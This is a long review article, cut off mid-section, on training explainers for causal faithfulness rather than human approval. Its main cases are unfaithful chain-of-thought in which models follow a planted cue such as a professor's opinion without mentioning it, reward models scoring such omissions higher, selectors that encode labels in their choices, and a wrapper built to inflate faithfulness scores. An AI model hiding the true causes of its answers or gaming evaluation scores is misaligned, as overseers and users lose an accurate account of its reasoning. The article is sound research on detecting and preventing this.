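# Training explainers on causal faithfulness instead of human approval

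## Explainers, faithfulness and the problem with human approval

Explainability research is the part of machine learning that tries to state why a model produced a particular output. A neural network computes its answer through millions or billions of numerical operations, and a person who reads the numbers learns almost nothing about why the network rejected one loan application and approved another. Researchers therefore build explainers, which are models, or modes of a model, that describe why some model, called the target model, behaved as it did. The explainer and the target can be separate, as when a small network marks the words in a film review that led a classifier to label it positive. They can also be the same model, as when a language model answers a question and writes out its reasons.

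*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes three common forms of explanation for text models. Highlights pick out parts of the input. Natural-language explanations give a reason in free text. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. People first used it to get better answers and only later began to read it as an explanation.

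*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what a person would have written, so its explanations are plausible but not necessarily faithful to the target model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it.

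They also asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the computation it describes, so it loses information, and every method would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

### A planted cue and a respectable reason

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a language model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose Mississippian from four options. When they added to the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, another of the options, the model switched to Hohokam. One version of its response explained that Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders and known for its maize and squash agriculture. This explanation sounds plausible but doesn't mention the professor. Another version,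 to the same prompt, said that Mississippian seemed the best fit, then mentioned the professor's choice and deferred to it.

The sentence about the professor is a cue, a phrase planted in a prompt so that researchers can measure its effect by taking it out again. Nothing else differs between the two prompts, so the cue gets the credit for the switch. (Most of the credit, anyway. Chua and Evans found that randomness and sensitivity to wording switch answers 1% to 5% of the time, against roughly 10% to 30% for the cues, so some of the switches are noise.)

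How often models fail to mention the cue depends on the model and on what counts as a mention. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model. Such models write a thinking text before their visible answer. Both texts acknowledged the hint in 32.4% of the cases, only the thinking text did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone reading only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 figures are based on keyword references to the hint, while Chua and Evans required the model's text to state that the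 cue had changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a serious objection to reading these omissions as unfaithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that any account in words must leave out most of a distributed computation, so a missing cue may only show that the account is incomplete. They drew 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one response in a batch would mention the hint. With a professor cue and batches of 16, that chance was close to 0.9 for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two Llama models. For less conspicuous cues (a metadata tag, a black square beside an option), the extra attempts hardly raised it. So some omissions are probably compression, but knowing this is little help to a person who gets a single response. The archaeology answer still leads its reader to wrongly expect Hohokam with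 or without the professor cue.

### What a rater can see

Developers commonly use preference training as the last stage of training a language model. People compare or rate responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When a response contains an explanation, the explanation affects the score.

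The rater of the Hohokam answer sees the question, the cue and the response, but not the earlier run in which the same model answered Mississippian. Without that run, the rater cannot tell which of the two explanations is true. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) makes this point about both reward models and human judges, who have access only to the generated text and so cannot check it against the decision process. The paper calls the resulting behaviour "CoT hacking" (CoT for chain of thought) and finds evidence of it in experiments with preference-trained models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation is.

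Chua and Evans tried to measure the bias this creates. They had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate responses from 0 to 10 for how well they followed instructions. It gave the archaeology answer a 9 and the answer that deferred to the professor a 0. They also compared responses that gave the same final answer but differed in whether they mentioned the cue. Across all the cues, excluding draws, the response that omitted the cue scored higher 63% of the time for Google's Gemini reasoning model and 71% for Alibaba's Qwen. Chua and Evans suggest that a rater who does not know about the switch may mistake a true statement about the cue for a hallucination, and that users may prefer a clean argument to one full of doubts.

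GPT-4o with a short prompt roughly approximates a real reward model. Some of the cues also came with an instruction to avoid bias, and a response that reports its own bias visibly breaks that instruction. The preference still held for the professor and black-square cues, which had no such instruction. The evidence is indirect but supports the argument.

Better raters would fix only part of this. An archaeologist would catch the Hohokam answer because its claim happens to be false. But if the professor had pointed to the correct option and the model had followed with a correct argument, the archaeologist would find no error.

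Measuring whether explanations help people do a task, instead of asking for their opinions, doesn't establish faithfulness either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's counterexample, a system highlights random content words whenever the target model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) cites earlier research finding that people sometimes prefer explanation techniques that carry little information about the model's predictions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explainer may aim to persuade, and persuasiveness doesn't indicate the quality of the explanation.

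A lot of research already relies on untested explanations like these. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, most of them from the year to mid-2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the central method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

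### Tests that run the target model again

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, but they can test it with interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the target model's input or activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), after which the model is rerun to see how its output changes. A faithfulness score uses the results of these tests as a measurable proxy for faithfulness, without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Since a computer can calculate the score many thousands of times, it can replace human ratings as a training objective.

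Masking, the oldest version of the test, removes or replaces part of the input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Deleting the words that the explanation highlights lowers confidence to 0.4, so the explanation scores 0.3, the size of the drop. The companion test keeps only the highlighted words and checks that confidence stays high. One worry with both tests is that a review with missing words is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so confidence may drop because the text is strange.

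Another approach scores an explanation by how well it helps a simulator, either a person or a model, predict the target model's answer to an edited input. This is called counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut after her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and adds, "I think the answer is no". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered no, and its stated reason was that the offence was minor. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion in passing but did not give it as a reason for the answer. Without the user's remark, the model answered yes. After training on the simulator's success, the model's reasoning contained an argument for yes, followed by a statement that it would adjust to the user's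 view. A simulator can infer from this that the model would answer yes if the remark were removed.

Researchers can also compare the causes stated in an explanation with the causes they measure. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man named Jordan who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model is asked why, and it answers that he was being helpful, but changes its answer to taking credit when the word "secretly" is added to the sentence. A faithful explanation of the second answer should cite "secretly" as a reason, but should not cite it if adding the word had made no difference.

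Without that second requirement, an explainer that mentioned every word in the prompt would pass. *The Probabilities Also Matter* therefore requires explanations to mention influential factors more often than others. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) measures this as a correlation between influence and mention, and proves that an explainer can't expect a score above zero without some information about which words have an effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the real effect of changing a whole concept in a question with the effect that the model's explanations imply.

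Other tests intervene on the network's internals or the written reasoning instead of the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts in the network that were active both when the model reasoned and when it answered directly. They switched those concepts off and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and some of the concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many of their settings, more than 20% of the responses that did not mention a cue passed this test as faithful, and in one setting 60% did.

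### Two meanings of "causal faithfulness"

The same response can pass one test and fail the other because they measure different things. The cue test checks whether the explanation names the causes of the answer, which Cheah and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness. The three-dots test checks whether the explanation is itself a cause of the answer, which they call causal faithfulness. *CASE* (2026) defines causal faithfulness strictly, requiring that the instruction influence the final answer only through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same path from prompt to reasoning to answer, and treats a hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning as a shortcut around it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes the two lines of research as complementary.

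Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Walk the Talk?* uses "causal concept faithfulness" for agreement between stated and real causes, which would be explanatory faithfulness in Cheah and colleagues' scheme. Cheah and colleagues list the original planted-cue experiments under causal faithfulness and an early study that tampered with the reasoning text under explanatory faithfulness. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, classify the same two studies the opposite way. Readers therefore have to go by the test each paper used, not the label.

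Lewis-Lim and colleagues also have the best evidence that reasoning can have one of these properties without the other. They tracked a model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step, in cases where a cue had changed that answer. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the cued answer rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue. The text helped produce the answer but left out the reason for it. With QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, the text acknowledged the cue but seems to have had little effect on the answer, since confidence started high and stayed roughly flat. These are averages, and confidence is only a sign of influence, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with any definition that treats the two properties as one.

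Barez and colleagues require faithfulness in both senses. The reasoning steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. Less strictly, they also want the reasoning to be sound. This report covers both senses because researchers have built training methods for each.

### Goodhart's law and models that explain themselves

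Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. This is often paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Human approval of explanations fits this pattern fairly well, and any faithfulness score might too. Sun points out that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly. Every test is therefore a proxy, and training that improves one score does not reliably improve the others. Hsia and colleagues raised masking scores without changing the explanations. An explainer can also use encoding, in which its choice of highlighted words reveals the answer regardless of what the words mean.

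Ten attempts to train explainers on such scores follow. The question for all of them is whether these scores are harder to game than human approval, or whether explainers just learn to game the scores instead. There is some reason to expect them to be harder to game, because persuasive text is enough to win over a rater, while a score that comes from rerunning the target model also depends on what that model does. But each test checks only a narrow range of behaviour, and an explainer needs to be right only about that range.

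The answer may also depend on whether the model explains itself. When the explainer is a separate network and the target model stays fixed, training can change only the explanation. A model that explains itself uses the same weights to answer and to explain, so training on its explanations can also change its answers, an effect known as behaviour drift. Training can then make explanation and behaviour agree by changing the behaviour. For example, Cheah and colleagues give a reward whenever influence and mention match, so a model that became immune to inserted words and never mentioned them would receive it every time. That might be a better model, but it would no longer be the one whose behaviour needed explaining.

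Self-explanation is attractive because a model might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside model trained on the same evidence lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that a model produces its self-explanation by the same process as its prediction, without being able to observe that process, and that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation of it. It also notes that merely asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, so behaviour can change before any training.

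Hase and Potts found signs of drift in their results. On two of the datasets, one of everyday moral questions and one of legal questions, their simulator became better at predicting the target model's answers to edited inputs. A second simulator, which saw the model's original answer but none of its reasoning, also improved. The gain therefore cannot have come from the reasoning; the model's answers had become more consistent with one another. Hase and Potts had tried to keep those answers steady by mixing edited inputs, with the model's own responses to them, into the training data.

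## Feature selectors that hid the answer in their selection

Feature selectors were among the first explainers that researchers trained on an automatic score. A feature selector picks out the few parts of an input that matter most to the target model's output, such as words in a film review or pixels in an image. To find these parts, popular methods like LIME and Kernel SHAP run the target model thousands of times for each input, while a trained selector needs a single pass through one network.

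Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method called L2X that trains two networks together. The selector reads the whole input and keeps k features, where the user sets k. The predictor sees only those features, with zeros in place of everything else, and estimates the target model's output. Training adjusts both networks to maximise one number:

average of log q(y | x_S)

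Here S is the set of features that the selector keeps for input x, x_S are their values, y is the target model's output, and q is the probability that the predictor assigns to that output. The logarithm reaches its maximum, zero, when the predictor gives the right output a probability of 1. Chen and colleagues wanted to find the k features that carry the most information about the target model's output, so they derived this objective from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Calculating the mutual information exactly is intractable for most models, so the predictor supplies an estimate, and maximising that estimate raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

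Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X kept ten words from each. When the network was given those ten words alone, it gave the same answer as on the full review 90.8% of the time. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews.

A year later Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, dropped the fixed k, so that the selector could keep two features for one input and eight for another. INVASE charges a price λ for each feature instead:

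average of ( log q(y | x_S) − λ|S| )

Keeping or dropping a feature is an all-or-nothing choice, which ordinary gradient training cannot handle directly. INVASE therefore trains its selector with reinforcement learning and uses a third network as a baseline to make the selector's reward less noisy.

Both objectives reward features from which a second network can guess the target model's output, regardless of how the target model computes it. If two features always rise and fall together and the target model uses only one, the selector can pick the other without penalty. Joint training also permits a much worse failure, in which the selector encodes the answer in its choice of features.

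### Two pixels that say nothing

Suppose the target model sorts photographs into cats and dogs. For every cat, the selector keeps pixel 1, in the top left corner. For every dog, it keeps pixel 2, next to it. Both pixels show background. The predictor soon learns to answer "cat" when pixel 1 is visible and "dog" when pixel 2 is, each time with probability 1, so the log-likelihood is zero and cannot improve. A selector that kept thirty pixels around the ears and muzzle could at best match this, and under INVASE's objective it would pay 30λ instead of λ. Training therefore favours the useless explanation. (Keeping no pixels at all for dogs would be cheaper still.)

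The selector is now classifying the whole image and passing the result to the predictor through the position of a pixel. This is called encoding, or label leakage. A person who sees pixel 1 highlighted would conclude that the target model looks at the corner of the photograph. Yet, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* points out, researchers commonly counted a highlight as faithful if the highlighted part was provably the predictor's only input, as pixel 1 was here. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines encoding in methods that give every feature an importance score.

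The same paper looked for encoding in text, which it calls "Trojan explanations". It trained a classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one jointly trained system from 2016, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% on four-way news classification (chance is 25%). For FRESH, a system that trains its selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. These results show that the positions carried information about the decisions, but not that the predictors used it. Positions might also differ between classes for reasons other than encoding.

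Chen and colleagues' result on film reviews cannot come from the selector encoding the answer in the positions of the words it chose. Their predictor averaged the words it received, which discards their positions, and they measured the 90.8% with the original target model, which was never trained with the selector. But their objective doesn't require either safeguard.

A selector can also encode its answer in words that look like a plausible explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a "dominant selector", which makes a decision from one part of the text and passes the predictor a different part that leads to the same decision. In its invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is short. The selector bases its decision on "Iran" but passes the predictor "disappointed", because it was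 also trained to imitate human highlights. A human rater would probably accept "disappointed" as an explanation, though they would reject the corner pixel at once.

### Why joint training favours encoding

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that the cat-and-dog solution optimises the penalised objective. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, then the best-scoring selector keeps at most one feature per input. The proof counts the available codes. Handwritten digits need ten, and a 784-pixel image offers 785, because the selector can keep any one pixel or none. When labels are uncertain, the selector needs a separate code for each set of probabilities that the predictor should output, but keeping up to two pixels gives 307,721 codes. L2X has no penalty, but its objective leads to the same solution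 when the user sets k to the smallest number of features that preserves accuracy.

Joint training also drops features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which test matters next, heart imaging if the level is abnormal and perhaps a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin level and then keep either the imaging features or the X-ray features. That choice already reveals to the predictor whether troponin was abnormal, so including troponin would increase the penalty for selecting features without improving the prediction. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin played a part in every prediction.

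Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, one of which only determined which of two formulas produced the label. That feature mattered for every input, but in theory neither L2X nor INVASE should ever select it. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. They attributed INVASE's partial success to incomplete optimisation, which implies that a better optimiser would have produced worse explanations.

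### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Encoding is hard to catch with the usual checks. One check runs the original target model on the masked inputs, but the model may respond to how unusual those inputs are. Another, known as ROAR, avoids that problem by retraining a model on the masked inputs, but the new model can then learn the code just as the predictor did.

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to mask each feature. The masking is therefore unrelated to the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the values it sees. Seeing only pixel 1 of a cat photograph would not make it more likely to predict "cat". The score for a set of explanations is the evaluator's accuracy when it sees only the selected features. The eleven-feature data has 2,048 possible subsets, few enough to train a separate model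 for each as a check. EVAL-X's scores were at most 0.03 below those of the dedicated models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Hsia and colleagues built encodings that score well on EVAL-X, and *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, 2024) proved that it can fail to rank honest selections above encoded ones.

REAL-X, from the same paper, builds this idea into the training of the explainer. Its predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs. Its selector then learns to pick features that let that predictor perform well, with a penalty for each feature picked. The two can also train in alternating steps, with similar results, because the selector's choices never affect the predictor's training. In the cat-and-dog example, pixel 1 appears equally often with cats and dogs in the predictor's training, so the predictor's output for that pixel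 is about 50-50 and the code doesn't help the selector. The selector has to find pixels whose values distinguish the animals. In the troponin example, it has to include troponin, because the predictor never learned to infer troponin from the choice of other features.

The table gives results on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks jointly.

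| Method | Digits: accuracy with its own predictor | Digits: accuracy with EVAL-X | X-rays: average rank from radiologists (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on images of digits while keeping one pixel per image. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among the ten digits. BASE-X signaled some 1s and 7s by selecting few or no pixels. On X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X; guessing would get about half right.

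Two radiologists looked at 50 X-rays, with each method's selections shown in random order. They judged which selections contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart and ranked the four methods, with ties allowed. REAL-X marked regions around the edge of the heart, where a radiologist would look. These rankings measure only plausibility, but the radiologists rejected selections that the joint objective had scored highly, so on this task human approval would have been harder to game than that objective.

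REAL-X selected the switching feature every time in the artificial data, but it also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, against 1.3% for INVASE. Its predictor is trained on randomly masked images, which leave about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels visible and practically never just five or ten, yet a sparse explanation shows it only a few. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) suggests that this mismatch explains why REAL-X predicted less accurately than the paper's own method.

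### Leakage without a code

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, asked what conditions a selector must satisfy to leak nothing. Their test compares two people who see the same selected features, only one of whom knows that this particular selector chose those features. The selector has label leakage if that knowledge changes the probability of any label, and feature leakage if it changes the probability of any hidden feature's value.

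For example, suppose the label is the sum of two independent random bits. A predictor that uses only the values it sees needs both bits to always get the sum right. But suppose the selector shows the first bit when both are 1, the second bit when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. A predictor that knows this scheme always gets the sum right from which bit is shown, if any, though it sees only 0.75 bits on average.

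Random masking during training, as in REAL-X, would stop the predictor from learning that scheme. But the selector can still exploit a predictor that uses only the values of the visible bits. When neither bit is visible, the best estimate of the sum is the average, 1. A selector that shows neither bit when they differ and both when they match gets a perfect prediction every time, while showing one bit on average. It can do this because it has access to the whole input and hides the bits whenever the default estimate is already correct.

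Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X does leak in practice. Their test data had ten random bits and a label computed from products of pairs of bits. The problem was small enough for them to calculate the best trade-off between accuracy and number of selected features that is possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all beat this limit, so all four must have leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features.

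They also proved that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. A selector that reads the whole input before choosing will generally break this rule. Their own method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), obeys it by starting with every feature hidden and revealing features in steps. At each step it either stops or reveals another feature, based only on the values already visible. It can't take a feature back, so the values that remain hidden can't have influenced the selection.

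On artificial data like Jethani and colleagues', SUWR always found the switching feature and at least 97% of the relevant features overall. It also beat REAL-X on images of digits and clothing, and correctly classified one pair of trousers from two small patches. REAL-X did worse on these image datasets than a method that uses the same pixels for every image, possibly because leakage makes overfitting easier.

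To keep this guarantee, SUWR has to make its first choice without seeing any of the input, using the same probabilities every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for explanations of a single feature, provided that feature values can occur in any combination. Even if one patch of an image is decisive, SUWR has to search for it, and every patch it reveals during the search stays in the explanation. On one artificial dataset, a fifth of the features it selected were irrelevant (about half REAL-X's rate on the same data). Each step also takes another run of the selector, which becomes slow for large inputs. The guarantee covers only SUWR's own predictions. If someone trains SUWR to imitate an existing target model, it shows which features suffice for the imitation, but the target model may have used others.

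### A blank is also data

Ellinson and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function. In theory, the predictor should receive only the values of the selected features. But a network needs an input of fixed length, so the unselected features are replaced with blanks, usually zeros, and the selector can encode the answer in the pattern of blanks.

Suppose an ice cream stall makes sales only on days of 25°C or more. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can keep the temperature on cold days and blank it out on warm ones, while the predictor learns to treat a blank as "warm". The predictions stay perfect and the explanations get shorter, so the loss falls. Ellinson and colleagues proved that this trick is available whenever the output depends on a feature only through the range in which its value falls. The selector that minimises the practical loss then differs from the one that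 minimises the intended loss. Jethani and colleagues' proofs required either a limit on the number of classes or branches that used different features, while Ellinson and colleagues' proof requires neither.

By the theorem, such a feature can also be left out of the selection at least as often as its most common range occurs. For a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, that means half the time. In tests on data of this kind, INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. The theorem shows only that the trick exists, not that training will find it, but these rates suggest that training found something close to it. If INVASE had always selected the switch, its share of relevant features found would have risen from 83–90% to almost 100%.

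Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, keeps joint training but replaces the blanks with realistic values. When the temperature is hidden, the predictor gets a temperature drawn at random from the training data, which looks like any other. The selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives m times the real value plus (1 − m) times the random one. The penalty on these weights starts near zero and rises during training, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to keep the weights low. Because the weights are continuous, ordinary gradient training works. A typical run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. The median run identified the switch feature 100% of the time.

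The formal protection is weaker than these results suggest. Ellinson and colleagues' argument assumes weights of exactly 0 or 1, and random values that fit the visible features. Hide&Seek uses fractional weights and draws each value independently, so an improbable combination of values could reveal which ones are fake. The researchers found no sign that the predictor had learned to spot such combinations, even with strongly correlated features. Hide&Seek also counts a feature as important only if its weight exceeds 0.5, so the explanation leaves out a feature with a weight of 0.4 even though a good part of its real value still reaches the predictor.

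Performance also dropped on more realistic inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and generated artificial labels from them so that the relevant features were known. On the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It still had the best balance between finding relevant features and avoiding irrelevant ones on those datasets. INVASE was clearly better on one of the datasets without a switch.

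Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts Oosterhuis and colleagues' experiment because the two papers define leakage differently. For Ellinson and colleagues, leakage means that the predictor learns to predict from the masking pattern, which REAL-X does prevent. Oosterhuis and colleagues also count it as leakage when a selector uses hidden values to choose what to show. Hide&Seek's selector uses the whole input to set the weights, so in general it fails this stricter condition too. Testing whether it finds the switch feature would not reveal this failure.

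## Faithfulness scores raised without better explanations

Jethani and colleagues exposed L2X's one-pixel explanations by checking them with a second score, EVAL-X. This check is useful only if a high score requires a good explanation. Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X and two older scores, and found they could raise all three without improving the explanations.

The older scores come from ERASER, a 2019 benchmark of text datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. Suppose the target model reads a text x and predicts the label ŷ with confidence f(ŷ | x), and an explainer highlights the words e. Then:

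comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x without e)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | e alone) − f(ŷ | x)

Comprehensiveness is the deletion test described earlier, and sufficiency is the companion test that keeps only the highlighted words. (ERASER gave sufficiency the opposite sign. Hsia and colleagues flipped it so that higher is better for both.)

In the earlier film-review example, removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.7 to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With only those words, its confidence is 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.1. Adding the two scores cancels the full-text confidence and leaves 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This sum can't exceed 1 for any explanation.

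Both scores remain in use. Sun uses versions of them that count how often the predicted label changes. When comparing highlighted phrases with highlighted single words, Sun removes the same number of words in each case.

### A classifier that treats masked text differently

Hsia and colleagues added a wrapper around the classifier without changing the classifier or its highlights. The wrapper contains a detector, a second network that sorts incoming texts into full texts, highlighted words alone, and texts with the highlighted words removed. For the two masked types, the detector also identifies which label the classifier had predicted from the full text, so it distinguishes five cases in a task with two labels.

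When the detector detects a full text, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal output. The wrapper sets the confidence in the predicted label to 1 if the input is only the highlighted words, and to 0 if it is the text with those words removed. In the film-review example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.3, so their sum reaches its maximum of 1.

The wrapped score is also misleading about how much evidence is left in the input. High comprehensiveness should mean that little evidence for the label remains after the highlighted words are removed. But the detector has to infer the label from the other words, so the wrapper succeeds only when they still reveal it.

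The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews (Movies) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), with 10% of each text highlighted. Attention ranks words by weights inside the network, Integrated Gradients by how sensitive the output is to each word, and LIME by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on masked texts.

| Highlighting method | Movies | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ | BoolQ, wrapped |
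|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's performance on full texts did not change on either dataset. The detector recognised 99% of full texts across the study's five datasets, so nearly all predictions and highlights stayed the same. Sufficiency rose by an average of 0.20 on BoolQ but only 0.05 on Movies, because the classifier was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words from Movies.

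With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than any real method did without it. The published figures for random highlights are identical on Movies and BoolQ, even for sufficiency, so one set is probably a copying error. But the result also holds on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, where random highlights scored 0.75 with the wrapper and no method scored above 0.31 without it.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues used a similar wrapper to change the explanations that LIME and SHAP produced, hiding a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature. The wrapper described here changes only the scores.

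### When ordinary training could find the same trick

Only someone who controls the target model can use the wrapper. Training a separate explainer to explain a fixed model can change the highlights but not the model's outputs on masked text. The wrapper is therefore a threat to benchmarks where entrants supply their own models, and to training methods that adjust the target model to improve its faithfulness score.

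One such method is UNIREX. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained a text classifier and a highlighter together to minimise

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

L_task penalises wrong labels, L_plaus penalises highlights that differ from human ones, and the α values set the weight of each term. The comprehensiveness term is

L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x without e)) + m

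CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. L_comp therefore falls as the classifier gets worse at labelling texts that lack the highlighted words. The margin m limits how much L_comp can fall this way. L_suff works similarly, but penalises the classifier for doing worse on the highlighted words alone than on the full text.

Gradients cannot pass through the step that picks the top-ranked words. In the basic design, L_comp and L_suff therefore update only the classifier, changing its behaviour to match the explanation, while the highlighter learns from the human highlights. A variant in which the classifier and highlighter share most of their network is a partial exception. A classifier that followed the wrapper's rule, labelling full texts correctly and giving wrong answers whenever the highlighted words are missing, would achieve the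 lowest possible L_comp.

Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers with fixed sources of highlights, which gives some idea of whether training finds this solution. Comprehensiveness was 0.171 with random words, 0.232 with human highlights, and 0.242 when they inverted the human highlights so that the unmarked words ranked highest. With Integrated Gradients it was 0.292. Accuracy was between 93% and 94% in every case.

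The words that people had considered irrelevant thus scored about as well as the ones they had considered relevant. The classifier may have come to rely on the inverted highlights, which would make them faithful, or it may have learned to lower its confidence when certain words are missing. The scores don't show which. Still, none of these classifiers came near the wrapper's scores, and random words did worst, so the classifiers had not fully learned the wrapper's trick. The margin may partly explain this.

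The trick also depends on how easy masked texts are to recognise. Hsia and colleagues' detector identified the right case between 77.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the dataset and the highlighting method. They acknowledge that it might fail if masked texts looked like ordinary ones.

### Masked inputs that look like nothing in the training data

Even without a wrapper, a classifier trained only on complete texts or images may react unpredictably to gaps. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, measured how much this distorts scores. They took explanations of an image classifier and replaced between 0% and 100% of each with noise, in six steps, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They removed the highlighted pixels and checked whether the scores reproduced that ranking.

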